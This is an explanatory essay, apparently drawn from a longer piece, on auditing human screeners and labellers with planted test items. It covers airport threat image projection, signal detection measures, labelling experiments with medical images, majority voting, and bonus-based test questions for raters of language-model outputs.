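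Badly aligned threats had little effect overall. The researchers estimate that without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag mattered much more. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the researchers left out images of simple, uncluttered bags. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the hit rate overstates how well screeners would detect a real threat, even when the planted image looks perfect.

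An auditor of AI raters could make the same mistake by always putting invented references in short, simple answers, where they may be too easy to catch even if they look entirely natural.

### Planting that never stops

Most audits plant flaws temporarily, and the auditor then applies the result to later work, where flaws are rarer. This can make the people audited look better than they are.

Because TIP runs permanently, a screener at an airport that plants threats in 2.9% of bags every day works under the same apparent prevalence whether a bomb is real or planted. Prevalence therefore doesn't make the hit rate on planted threats overstate the hit rate on real ones. Unrealistic planted threats still inflate the measured hit rate, however long the planting continues.

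Even constant planting helps only with the kinds of threat in the library. A new type of weapon that nobody has added to it stays as rare as before.

Permanent planting also takes time, though only a modest amount at 2.9%. A rater who handles 1,000 outputs a month would spend 29 of them on planted flaws. Researchers have tried to get the benefit in less time, for instance with short bursts of frequent targets, but airports mostly accept the constant loss of time.

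The feedback message creates a more serious problem. Buser and colleagues repeat Schwaninger's 2009 warning that screeners who only ever meet planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the message shows that nothing was planted. The message appears after the screener has flagged something suspicious, so this mistake could let through a real bomb that the screener had already noticed. TIP cannot detect this failure, because it records a hit as soon as the screener presses the button and a planted threat never reaches the hand search.

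Covert tests can detect it because the object is really in the bag. Frequent tests also give screeners a reason to expect real threats. A company auditing its raters could avoid the problem by not revealing which flaws it planted, but the raters would then lose the feedback.

The covert tests measured what screeners miss while TIP is running, not what they would miss without any planting. The covert objects were real and did not come from the software, but the screeners had been seeing a planted threat in about one bag in 35. They missed 21% of the covert objects. If permanent planting raises detection, as airports hope, they would have missed more without it, but the data do not show how much more. The link between planted and covert results does not answer this, because everyone's miss rate could rise while the same screeners remained the best and the worst.

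The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced TIP in late 1999 and shut it down immediately after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fearing that it would cause delays and panic. According to GAO, the new Transportation Security Administration was only beginning to bring it back in 2003, with many more threat images. The gap does not allow a clean comparison of screening with and without planted threats, because over the same period the government replaced the private companies' screeners with a federal workforce of more than 50,000.

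A proper experiment would switch planting off in some lanes, give the screeners there time to get used to its absence, and run the same covert tests in every lane. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 21% to 28%, it would need about 590 covert tests with planting and 590 without. The total is about as many as Buser's airport ran in four years, and half of them would have to be run in lanes where the airport expected screeners to miss more real threats.

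## Laboratory attempts to raise detection by adding known targets

In a laboratory, researchers can test the same people with and without added known targets, a comparison airport staff would hesitate to run because it could put passengers at risk. The researchers also know which images are harmless, so they can count false alarms. Most of them wanted to counteract the low-prevalence effect, but their results also show how much dense planting changes the behavior an auditor is trying to measure.

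### Decoys and bursts

In 2007, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Neither having two people search together nor forcing slower answers helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Another idea was to add decoys, common targets that give people something to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that decoys helped only when they were the same kind of object as the rare target. People looking for any tool found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But using a water bottle as a decoy in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

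Bursts of frequent targets worked better. Volunteers practised on 300 simulated luggage X-rays, half of which contained a weapon, and then searched 1,000 X-rays without feedback, only 2% of which contained one. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images among these, with a weapon in half of the images, and gave feedback in those blocks. The volunteers did not miss a larger share of weapons at 2% prevalence than at 50%. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to judge how common weapons were because they got feedback nowhere else.

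Of the 1,400 images, 200 contained a planted weapon, so the planting rate was 14% and the apparent prevalence was about 16%. The extra misses disappeared, but false alarms rose and sensitivity stayed about the same.

### Fewer misses without better judgment

In signal detection theory, a lower criterion would have exactly this result. Let H be the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound items, then

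d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

Here d′ is the sensitivity, and the criterion, c, is how far the person's threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres of the two curves. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "flawed".

Suppose a rater catches 70% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 7% of sound outputs, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.48. If heavy planting lowers c to −0.16 without changing d′, the rater will catch 88% of flaws and raise false alarms on 20% of sound outputs. The miss rate drops from 30% to 12%, although the rater is no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. If 1% of ordinary outputs are flawed, this rater would catch about two more flaws per 1,000 outputs and wrongly mark down about 130 more sound ones.

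An auditor who planted only flawed items would see the improvement in detection but miss any increase in false alarms. A rater who marked everything as flawed would get a perfect score. Measuring false alarms requires sound items with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one rater's false alarms from 7% to 20%, the auditor would need about 105 of these items before the change and 105 after. They take up the rater's time but hardly affect the apparent prevalence of flaws when flaws are rare, because nearly all the ordinary items they replace are also sound.

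### Simulated breast screening at 44% prevalence

Chen and Howe tested much denser planting. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe reasoned that if only one person did the first reading, the time saved could go to extra images with known tumours, which they called catch trials. They hoped to show that this would improve sensitivity without adding work, and then arrange a clinical trial.

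In their first experiment, people searched noisy images for a faint letter T, which stood for a malignant tumour. A T appeared in 4% of the images, and a similar-looking L, which stood for a benign tumour, appeared in another 4%. Seven pairs of observers did the double reading. Thirteen of these 14 people also worked alone with catch trials, which raised the share of images containing a T to 44%, corresponding to a planting rate of about 42%. Twenty other people acted as reviewers.

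Chen and Howe told the observers that they had added the catch trials to raise prevalence, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists about this. Observers got feedback only on catch trials, apart from some initial practice. They also had to confirm every answer, which reduced accidental responses.

The second experiment followed almost the same procedure with more realistic images. The target was a pale disc with a fuzzy edge, and the harmless lookalike had a sharp edge. In both experiments, Chen and Howe calculated hits and false alarms from the ordinary images alone, after review. They then used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, to estimate the odds that each measure was higher or lower with catch trials. The table shows those odds as probabilities.

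| Effect of catch trials compared with double reading | Probability, letters | Probability, discs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| Higher false alarm rate | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Higher sensitivity (d′) | 76% | 46% |
| Lower criterion (readier to report a target) | 92% | 92% |

Only the rise in false alarms in the second experiment is beyond reasonable doubt. False alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, which Chen and Howe considered too high for a screening service. The hit rate probably rose in both experiments. Sensitivity may have improved slightly for the letters, but there is no sign that it did for the discs. The odds for the criterion are 11.36 to 1 in both experiments, an exact match that could be a copying error.

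The two arrangements also used reviewers differently. In double reading, a reviewer saw only the images the pair disagreed on. With catch trials, one reviewer checked every ordinary image the observer had flagged, and a second checked those the first had rejected. Either reviewer could confirm a target.

This difference cannot explain why both hits and false alarms rose. Suppose each observer wrongly flags 10% of images, independently of the other, and each reviewer wrongly confirms half of what they see. The final false alarm rate would then be 10% with double reading and 7.5% with catch trials. If everyone judged images the same way under both arrangements, catch trials should have produced fewer false alarms and fewer hits. Someone must have become more willing to report a target, most likely the observers, who saw all the extra targets.

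Knowing about the planting evidently did not cancel its effect. A company may want to tell its raters about planted flaws to be fair, but it should not assume that the raters will then correct for the effect.

Catch trials also changed how long people searched. In the first experiment, observers took an average of 22.8 seconds with catch trials to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds in double reading. For 1,000 such images, that is 6.3 hours of work instead of 3.8. In the second experiment, this time hardly changed (14.9 against 15.2 seconds), but observers reported targets in 9.7 seconds instead of 17.6.

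A model by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert explains part of this. It has one threshold for deciding that something is a target and another for giving up the search. When targets are common, people need less evidence to report one but search longer before giving up. The letter results fit both predictions, while the disc results fit only the first. Wolfe and Van Wert had also tested simulated baggage with a target in 98% of images. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), false alarms rose, but people reported targets no faster. Hurried answers therefore probably don't fully explain the false alarms.

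Chen and Howe's observers were mostly undergraduates with no training in mammography, so radiologists might respond differently. Chen and Howe saw no reason to expect better results from radiologists, since they also raise false alarms on about 20% of healthy mammograms. But that figure comes from the Boston study, and the Swedish radiologists flagged far fewer healthy women in ordinary screening, so radiologists' usual false alarm rate may be quite different from the students'.

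### When sensitivity rises as well

According to Chen and Howe, bursts raised sensitivity (d′) in two other experiments, one with cytologists looking for cervical cancer and one with newly trained airport screeners. The bursts also made both groups more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe suggest that rarity had lowered sensitivity in those tasks, so the bursts could restore it. In the 2007 luggage experiment, rarity had affected only the criterion.

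Mixed results like these are expected. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a future study of prevalence and sensitivity could plausibly find anything from a 0.66 standard deviation advantage at low prevalence to a 0.92 advantage at medium prevalence.

Some apparent changes in sensitivity may come from the way researchers calculate it. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 security officers search simulated bags and used instructions to make them more or less cautious. When the officers became readier to report a prohibited item, d′ fell, although the instructions should have changed only their criterion. A different measure stayed constant:

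d_a = √( 2 / (1 + b²) ) × ( z(H) − b·z(F) )

The slope, b, is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by its spread for bags with a threat. If the two spreads are equal, b is 1 and d_a equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues used a slope of 0.6, so the spread is about 1.7 times as large when a threat is present.

With that slope, the rater in the earlier example would gain less from becoming more willing to report flaws. As false alarms rose from 7% to 20%, misses would fall from 30% to 18% instead of to 12%. Sensitivity calculated with the d′ formula would drop from 2.0 to about 1.75, even though the rater's discrimination had not changed.

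This bias lowers the d′ measured with bursts, so it cannot explain the higher d′ of the cytologists and screeners. Their improvement may have been real, and even larger than it looked. If the fuzzy discs had a similar slope, the unchanged d′ in Chen and Howe's second experiment could also hide a small improvement. The false alarms remain under either calculation, so an auditor should report both error rates, not only a single measure of skill.

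### How long the effect lasts

Chen and Howe used permanent planting because earlier experiments had suggested that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. The 2007 experiment already fits poorly with such a short effect, because misses stayed low across the about 100 ordinary images it had for every burst. However, the ordinary images shown to each volunteer contained only 20 weapons.

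More recent evidence also points to a longer effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people used an online app to classify pictures of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. Each block had 80 pictures, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and was run with or without feedback. After a block with 50% melanomas and feedback, people were more willing to answer "melanoma" in the next block. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the delay between blocks, which could last overnight, made no significant difference.

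The carry-over was modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. It affected the criterion, with little or no change in d′. A block with 20% melanomas and feedback made people more cautious afterwards, while blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

The disagreement may come from the tasks. Each of Wolfe's pictures showed one lesion to classify, so nobody could give up searching too early. A drop from 50% to 20% is also much less noticeable than a drop to 2%. Still, a company that audits its raters with an occasional burst of flawed items and feedback should not assume that the raters' judgments will return to normal by the next morning. They may mark down more sound answers than usual, and the company would then use those ratings for training. Withholding feedback would probably reduce this risk.

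### Flaws of the same kind

The water bottle result suggests that planting helps people find only the kind of thing planted. Becker and colleagues tested this more directly by scattering single known targets through the work, much as airports do with projected threats. They first had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 scattered images that all contained a T raised the hit rate about as much as adding a single block of 50 images, half of which contained a T.

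In the next experiment, students looked for two rare targets, a T and an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary images. The researchers added 50 images with known targets and varied how many contained each letter. Students' detection of a letter improved most when all 50 added images contained it. When none contained it, detection did not improve, and the hit rate was slightly but not significantly lower than without planting.

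Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested a reason. Of the 50 planted targets, 40 were of one kind and 10 of the other. The students looked first at items that resembled the common planted target, but they did not inspect more items before giving up. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. A rater who keeps finding invented references might similarly check the references first.

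Becker and colleagues think that planting improved sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms did not. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. In their fourth experiment, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. If false alarms started at 1%, a change in criterion that produced this gain would have raised them only to about 1.6%, which would be easy to miss. The eye movements are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed.

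The fourth experiment also tested planting without feedback, again with 40 targets of one kind and ten of the other. Without feedback, planting improved detection of the common kind only. With feedback, there was weak evidence that it helped with the rarer kind too. The ten rarer targets made up 5% of all the images, so even a fairly high planting rate may do little for a particular kind of flaw if the auditor never tells raters what they missed.

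Planted targets can work without exactly matching natural ones. The 2007 bursts used different guns and knives from those in the ordinary images and still reduced misses. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of weapons might help people find weapons in general, but they did not test this.

Kinds of flaw are harder to define in written outputs. A rater might treat an invented court case and an invented journal article as the same kind, and a wrong date in a biography as another. An auditor could test this by adding invented journal articles to one group's outputs but not the other's, and including the same few invented court cases and wrong dates in both. If the first group caught more of the court cases but no more of the wrong dates, the auditor could learn little from its results on journal articles about how often raters miss wrong dates in ordinary work.

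## Medical image labellers given different shares of positive test items

Chen and Howe's catch trials changed how people judged the ordinary images as well as the planted ones. A company that trains a model on such judgments would be using altered labels. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, traced this effect from the test images to the labels and then to the trained models.

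They ran their experiment on DiagnosUs, the app Wolfe used for his skin lesion study, where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the authors are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 participants judged whether single white blood cells were blasts, which are abnormal cells associated with acute leukaemia. A blast corresponds to a flaw in an audit, and a normal cell to a sound item.

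### Two mixtures of test images

A third of the images were known-answer items, and the app showed the correct answer after each one. It showed nothing after the other two thirds, the ordinary images, which stood for a customer's paid work. The researchers also knew the correct answers for these, so they could count the errors. The app ranked labellers only on the known-answer images. Prizes ranged from $30 for first place to $1 for twelfth, and labellers had to label at least 200 images to win one.

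The researchers randomly assigned the app's users to two arms of the experiment. Blasts made up 20% of the ordinary images in both arms, but 20% of the known-answer images in one arm and 50% in the other. Within each arm, one group answered yes or no and another gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

| In every 300 images | 20% arm | 50% arm |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer blasts | 20 | 50 |
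| Known-answer normal cells | 80 | 50 |
| Ordinary blasts | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary normal cells | 160 | 160 |
| All blasts | 60 (20%) | 90 (30%) |

With this many sound test items in the stream, the formula for apparent prevalence needs another term:

q = s + (1 − s − g)p

Here s is the planting rate, p is the natural prevalence, and g is the share of all items that are sound known-answer items. In the 50% arm, s and g were both 16.7%, so q = 0.167 + 0.667 × 0.20 = 30%. In the 20% arm, s was 6.7% and g was 26.7%, so q equalled the natural prevalence of 20%.

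An auditor who plants flaws can therefore keep them from seeming more common by adding enough sound items with known answers. This took four normal cells per blast when 20% of cells were blasts, but if 1% of outputs were flawed, it would take 99 sound items per planted flaw. Ten planted flaws would then require 1,000 test items, a full month's work for a rater who handles 1,000 outputs a month.

Among images that came with feedback, blasts were two and a half times as common in the 50% arm as in the other arm, but across all images they were only one and a half times as common.

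### Fewer misses and more false alarms

In the 20% arm, individual labellers missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the ordinary images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the normal cells. In the 50% arm, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so their errors were split much more evenly between misses and false alarms. The ordinary images were the same in both arms, so the difference in errors came from the test images.

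This isn't necessarily an improvement. Take a labeller in the middle of the ranges for the 20% arm, who misses 37.5% of blasts and raises false alarms on 12.5% of normal cells. That corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. If the labeller's criterion moved until both error rates were equal, with no change in sensitivity, both would be about 23%. In 1,000 ordinary images, of which 200 show blasts, missed blasts would fall from 75 to 46, but false alarms would rise from 100 to 185. (These are calculations from the bell-curve model and not measurements from the 50% arm.)

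The labels would then contain more errors in total but fewer misses, which matter most in cancer diagnosis. Epping and colleagues recommend balanced feedback mainly where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. For a company training a chatbot, false alarms could do more harm overall if sound answers greatly outnumber flawed ones.

### Nine labellers and the same mistake

Companies often have several people label each item and take the majority answer, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Epping and colleagues simulated this by randomly drawing nine answers for each image, 100 times over. In the 20% arm, the majority of yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of the blasts, but had a false alarm rate below 3%. Majorities in the 50% arm again missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms.

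The majority vote of nine labellers missed only about a quarter fewer blasts than a single labeller did. If each labeller had an independent 37.5% chance of missing any blast, the majority would miss 22%. But some blasts look much more like normal cells than others. Suppose 70% of blasts are easier, 25% of labellers miss each easier blast, and 65% miss each harder one. Individuals would then miss 37% on average, and majorities of nine would miss 28%, as they did in the experiment. With more labellers, the majority would eventually catch every easier blast and miss every harder one, so its miss rate would settle at 30% and never fall below about 28%.

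The case of three labellers shows why. Suppose each is right about a particular image with probability p, independently of the others. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

One labeller does better than a majority vote of three when p > 3p² − 2p³. Dividing by p and rearranging gives (2p − 1)(p − 1) > 0. Since p is less than 1, the second factor is negative, so the first must be too, and p is below one half. Voting makes the more common answer more likely to be the result, whether or not it is correct.

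| Chance that one labeller misses a blast | Majority of three misses it | Majority of seven misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |

The 51.1% in the third row comes from real data. Epping and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with Vanderbilt University students, first reported in *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021). In one, 39 students classified blood cells in blocks with 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students did two blocks at 50%, and then one group did twelve blocks at 10% while the other did twelve at 90%. The researchers told students the proportion before each block and gave feedback only during practice.

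At 10% prevalence, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the miss rate for majority votes rose with group size, up to seven students. At 90% prevalence, the false alarm rate also started above one half and rose with group size. In nearly all the other conditions, larger groups made fewer errors of both kinds. Judging by the table, if every blast had been equally hard, a majority vote of seven students would have missed only about one percentage point more of the blasts than a single student. A company could pay for seven labels per image and get no benefit for the rare cases it cares about most.

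Overall accuracy does not show this failure. *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2022) reports that the students averaged 67% accuracy at a prevalence of 10% and 68% at a prevalence of 50%. A student who called every cell normal in the 10% blocks would have scored 90%. Together with the miss rate, the 67% implies false alarms on roughly 30% of normal cells, so the students were poor at telling the cells apart as well as cautious about reporting blasts.

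A shared change in caution has a larger effect when labellers vote. If a rise in the criterion increases the share of labellers who miss a borderline blast from 45% to 60%, the chance that a majority of nine misses it rises from 38% to 73%. The labellers in this example don't influence one another, but they tend to make the same error because they all apply a similar threshold to the same difficult image.

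Voting works well when most people are right about most items. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, which also used answers from an app, simple voting was 78.2% accurate, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Choosing the best performers and giving more weight to people who had done well in training added three to four percentage points. But if positives are rare among the training items, weights based on accuracy could favour labellers who are reluctant to call an item positive.

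### From labels to trained networks

Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on the crowd labels for the ordinary images. They started from GoogLeNet, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and adapted it to blood cells. They trained each network on about 80% of the images and tested it against the correct answers for the rest. They repeated this with 100 different divisions of the images.

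Networks trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% arm missed 24% of blasts. Those trained on labels from the 50% arm missed significantly fewer but raised slightly more false alarms. The pictures and correct answers were the same for both, so the networks differed because the labellers had seen different test images.

The 24% is slightly lower than the 28% of blasts that the crowd had mislabelled. Epping and colleagues take this to mean that networks may not fully inherit the bias in their labels. A network can partly overcome scattered labelling errors because it learns what most blasts have in common, so it may recognise one that the crowd mislabelled. It is less likely to overcome errors that all affect the same kind of cell.

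The error bars on the crowd and network results are too narrow. They show how much the average varied over 100 redraws of answers or divisions of images, all using the same labellers and cells. The researchers also used each normal cell in four orientations to get 750 ordinary images from 300 originals. A new set of people and cells could give noticeably different rates.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

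A yes-or-no answer does not show how confident the labeller was. In the 20% arm, where any probability above 50% counted as reporting a blast, individuals who gave probabilities missed about as many blasts as those who answered yes or no. But when the researchers averaged nine probabilities, the crowd missed far fewer blasts than the yes-or-no crowd. A few confident labellers can pull the average above 50% even when most of the group gives probabilities slightly below it.

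An earlier experiment on the same task found a similar benefit. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, had 200 online workers answer yes or no and another 200 give probabilities, with no feedback during the test. Individual accuracy was 66.3% in both groups, but crowd accuracy was 82.9% with yes-or-no answers and 88.2% with probabilities.

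Probabilities also allow a company to correct labels afterwards. Epping and colleagues used a formula that adjusts the log-odds of each answer:

ln( f / (1 − f) ) = α ln( p / (1 − p) ) + β

Here p is the probability a labeller gave and f is the corrected probability. A value of α above 1 makes answers more extreme, and a positive β raises every corrected probability of a blast. The researchers chose α and β to fit the known-answer images, then applied the correction to the ordinary ones. They did this for each labeller first, averaged the corrected answers in groups of nine, and then fitted the formula again to the averages.

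| Labels from the 20% arm | Individuals: misses | Individuals: false alarms | Crowds of nine: misses | Crowds of nine: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | below 3% |
| Probabilities as given | 35–40% | 10–15% | well below 28% | below 3% |
| Probabilities corrected for each labeller | about 58% | about 3% | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same, with the crowd average also corrected | – | – | about 9% | about 3% |

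Correcting each labeller separately led to many more misses. Epping and colleagues call this overcorrection and note that each person had seen fairly few known-answer images. But accurate probabilities would have much the same effect. When only 20% of cells are blasts and a labeller's evidence is weak, an accurate probability will rarely exceed 50%, even for a real blast. Under the bell-curve model, a labeller with a d′ of 1.5 who reports a blast only when it is more likely than not will miss 58% of blasts and raise false alarms on 5% of normal cells, which is very close to what the correction produced.

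The second correction works because several weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose three labellers each say that a cell has a 35% chance of being a blast. Their average is 35%, so the crowd calls the cell normal. But each estimate is above the typical 20%, and if the labellers' evidence is independent, the combined probability is 71%. In one of the datasets, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Correcting the averages moved many of these above 50% and added few false alarms.

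This result gives auditors an alternative to balanced test items. The crowd labels with 9% misses came from the 20% arm, where the test images left the apparent prevalence unchanged. A company that asks for probabilities can use representative known-answer items and correct the crowd's caution afterwards. If half of its known-answer items are flawed, it will also have to adjust for the lower prevalence in ordinary work. For a drop from 50% to 20%, it would subtract about 1.4 (the natural logarithm of 4) from β.

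The corrected labels also helped the networks. Among networks trained on labels from the 20% arm, those given corrected crowd averages missed the fewest blasts. The abstract of a companion paper, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, similarly reports that networks trained on corrected probabilities were more accurate and closer to expert judgments.

### An audit that changes the product

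Labelling companies use known-answer items to check people's work, but in this experiment the choice of those items also changed how people labelled the other images. A company that switched from the first mixture to the second would get different labels for the same images and train a different model.

The audit could still measure the current work correctly. Epping and colleagues divided the pictures between the two sets at random, and the app gave feedback only after a labeller had answered, so labellers had no obvious reason to treat the two kinds of image differently. The miss rate on the test images should therefore be a fair guide to the miss rate on the ordinary images in the same arm, but it would be a poor guide to what the same people would miss with a different mix of test items. A company would need to record the composition of its test items along with the labels, as it would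 any other change in how it produced its training data.

Epping and colleagues propose using two separate sets of known-answer items. One would be used only for measurement and would match the prevalence in ordinary work. The other would be used for feedback and would have whatever share of positives best counteracts the labellers' bias. This would stop the company from confusing training with measurement, but the feedback would still influence how labellers judged the measurement set. If flaws were as rare as 1% of items, the measurement set would also need 99 sound items for each flawed one.

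### Prevalence, feedback and prizes

Labellers in the 50% arm saw more blasts, received more feedback about blasts and had a different way to win a prize. Each of these differences could have made them more willing to report a blast, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The prizes in the 20% arm rewarded labellers for being cautious about calling an image a blast. The yes-or-no contests ranked labellers by their accuracy on the known-answer images. A labeller with a d′ of 1.5 would score 82.5% by missing 37.5% of the blasts, but 84.6% by missing 58%. In the 50% arm, the same labeller would do best by making both kinds of error equally often. Labellers who were only learning how to win would therefore have shifted in the direction the researchers observed.

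The share of positive items also affects which mistakes feedback shows people. Suppose a labeller misses 23% of blasts, raises false alarms on 23% of the other images, and sees 67 known-answer images, a third of the minimum of 200. In the 20% arm, feedback would show about three misses and twelve false alarms, so the labeller would naturally respond by reporting fewer blasts. In the 50% arm, it would show about eight of each. Wolfe suggests that people respond to feedback in roughly this way, by trying to balance the two kinds of mistake.

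Other experiments suggest that seeing more positives has little effect without feedback. In Wolfe's study on the same app, people needed more evidence to report a melanoma at 20% prevalence than at 50%, but only when they got feedback. Without it, the average criterion was almost the same (0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%). *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) found the same pattern with blood cells in 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, none of whom knew the prevalence. When blasts became rarer, both groups grew more cautious if they got feedback and showed no significant change if they did not.

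The novices' caution also lasted after the feedback stopped. Some novices had already done a block with feedback, which ended at 20% prevalence. They began the next block, where half the cells were blasts and they got no feedback, with an average criterion of 0.89. Novices who had not yet had any feedback averaged 0.04 under the same conditions. Feedback on a third of the images in the DiagnosUs contests could therefore have affected judgments of the other two thirds. The medical professionals' criterion shifted less than the novices' did, so a company that hires specialists might see a smaller effect.

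The Vanderbilt students got no feedback during the main experiment, but they knew the proportion of blasts in each block and missed a larger share of blasts when blasts were rare. An auditor who tells raters how many flaws to expect could therefore shift their judgments even without giving them feedback.

A further experiment could separate the effect of feedback from that of overall prevalence. One group would see blasts in 50% of known-answer images and 20% of ordinary ones, as before. The other would see them in 20% of known-answer images and 35% of ordinary ones. Blasts would make up 30% of all images for both groups, so the groups would differ only in how the blasts were split between known-answer images, which carry feedback and prizes, and ordinary ones. Paying half of each group a fixed fee instead of prizes would show how much the prizes mattered.

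The experiment also had no arm without test images, so it does not show how far the 20% arm's labels already differed from those of labellers nobody was checking. Many flaws an auditor might care about are rarer than 20%. If a third of a rater's items were test items and half of those were flawed, a natural prevalence of 20% would become an apparent prevalence of 30%, as it did here, but a natural prevalence of 1% would become 17%.

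## Test questions for paid annotators of language-model outputs

The prizes in the blood cell contests may have changed how the labellers answered. Paid raters of language-model outputs have similar reasons to change how they work when they are tested. If a test decides their bonus, they may work just hard enough to pass it, or learn to recognise the test items. The best-known rule for how many test items to use does not account for either possibility.

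### The square-root rule

The rule dates from 2013, when Liu, Steyvers and Ihler published *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. They asked how a company should divide a worker's time between known-answer items, which show how good the worker is, and ordinary items, which supply the answers the company wants.

In their simplest model, workers estimate a quantity such as a price. Each answer is the true value plus the worker's constant personal bias plus random noise with variance σ². The company estimates each worker's bias from k known-answer items, subtracts it from that worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers. If r workers answer each ordinary item, the average squared error is

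(σ²/r) (1 + 1/k)

The 1/k comes from the error in estimating the biases. More known-answer items reduce it, but a worker who gives ℓ answers in total then has only ℓ − k left for ordinary items, and r falls in proportion. The company should therefore minimise

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k = ℓ, so the best k is √(ℓ + 1) − 1, or roughly the square root of ℓ.

| Answers per worker | Known-answer items | Share of the work |
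|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The exact number of known-answer items matters little. For 1,000 answers, using 10 or 100 instead of 32 raises the squared error by only about 5%. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best number is about √(3ℓ) for ℓ answers, or 55 in 1,000.

This rule is meant to make the answers to ordinary items accurate, which takes fewer test items than measuring a rater accurately. If all 32 test items were planted flaws and the rater truly missed 30% of flaws, the measured miss rate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. If half the test items were sound, the standard error would be 11 points.

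The rule also assumes that workers can't tell which items are tests and that testing doesn't change their bias. Epping and colleagues found that the mix of test items changed how labellers judged the other items. If that happens, the bias the company is trying to correct depends partly on how it tests.

A company needs fewer known-answer items if it also judges workers by how well they agree with one another on ordinary items. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler used all the answers jointly to do this, the best number of known-answer items per worker fell to about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of answers each worker gives and n is the number of ordinary items. With 1,000 answers per worker and 10,000 ordinary items, that is 10 per worker. With very many ordinary items, one known-answer item per worker is enough.

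Some questions with known answers are still necessary because agreement among raters cannot reveal a bias they all share. In one data set, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low.

The joint method also works poorly when workers have biases that the statistical model leaves out. In simulations of this case, the best number of known-answer items rose to almost half of all answers, and even with that many, the joint method did worse than the simple one.

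### Working to the pass mark

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, instead assume that raters respond to incentives. In their model, the company cannot see how carefully a rater works, so it estimates the rater's quality from the answers to n known-answer items and pays a bonus if the estimate is above a pass mark. The rater knows this and weighs the chance of the bonus against the effort.

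If raters worked at a fixed level above the pass mark, their chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially as the number of test questions, n, increased. But the result of a longer test is more predictable, so raters need a smaller margin above the pass mark and can be less careful.

Suppose each test item gives a score that varies around the rater's true quality, θ, with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark for the average score is τ. If the bonus is B, then raising θ slightly increases the expected bonus at a rate of

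B √( n/2π ) exp( −n(θ − τ)²/2 )

The marginal gain in expected bonus from taking more care is the bonus multiplied by the height of a bell curve centred on the pass mark. The rater takes more care until the extra effort is no longer worth the increase in expected bonus. As the number of test questions, n, increases, the curve gets narrower, so a rater already well above the pass mark gains almost nothing from more care. The rater's margin above the pass mark shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n).

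The table applies this formula to a rater who chooses a margin of 0.3 when there are 25 test items, assuming that each extra bit of care takes the same effort.

| Test items | Chance of failing if care stays fixed | Margin a strategic rater chooses | Strategic rater's chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.7% | 0.30 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 0.19 | 2.8% |
| 400 | about one in a billion | 0.11 | 1.3% |

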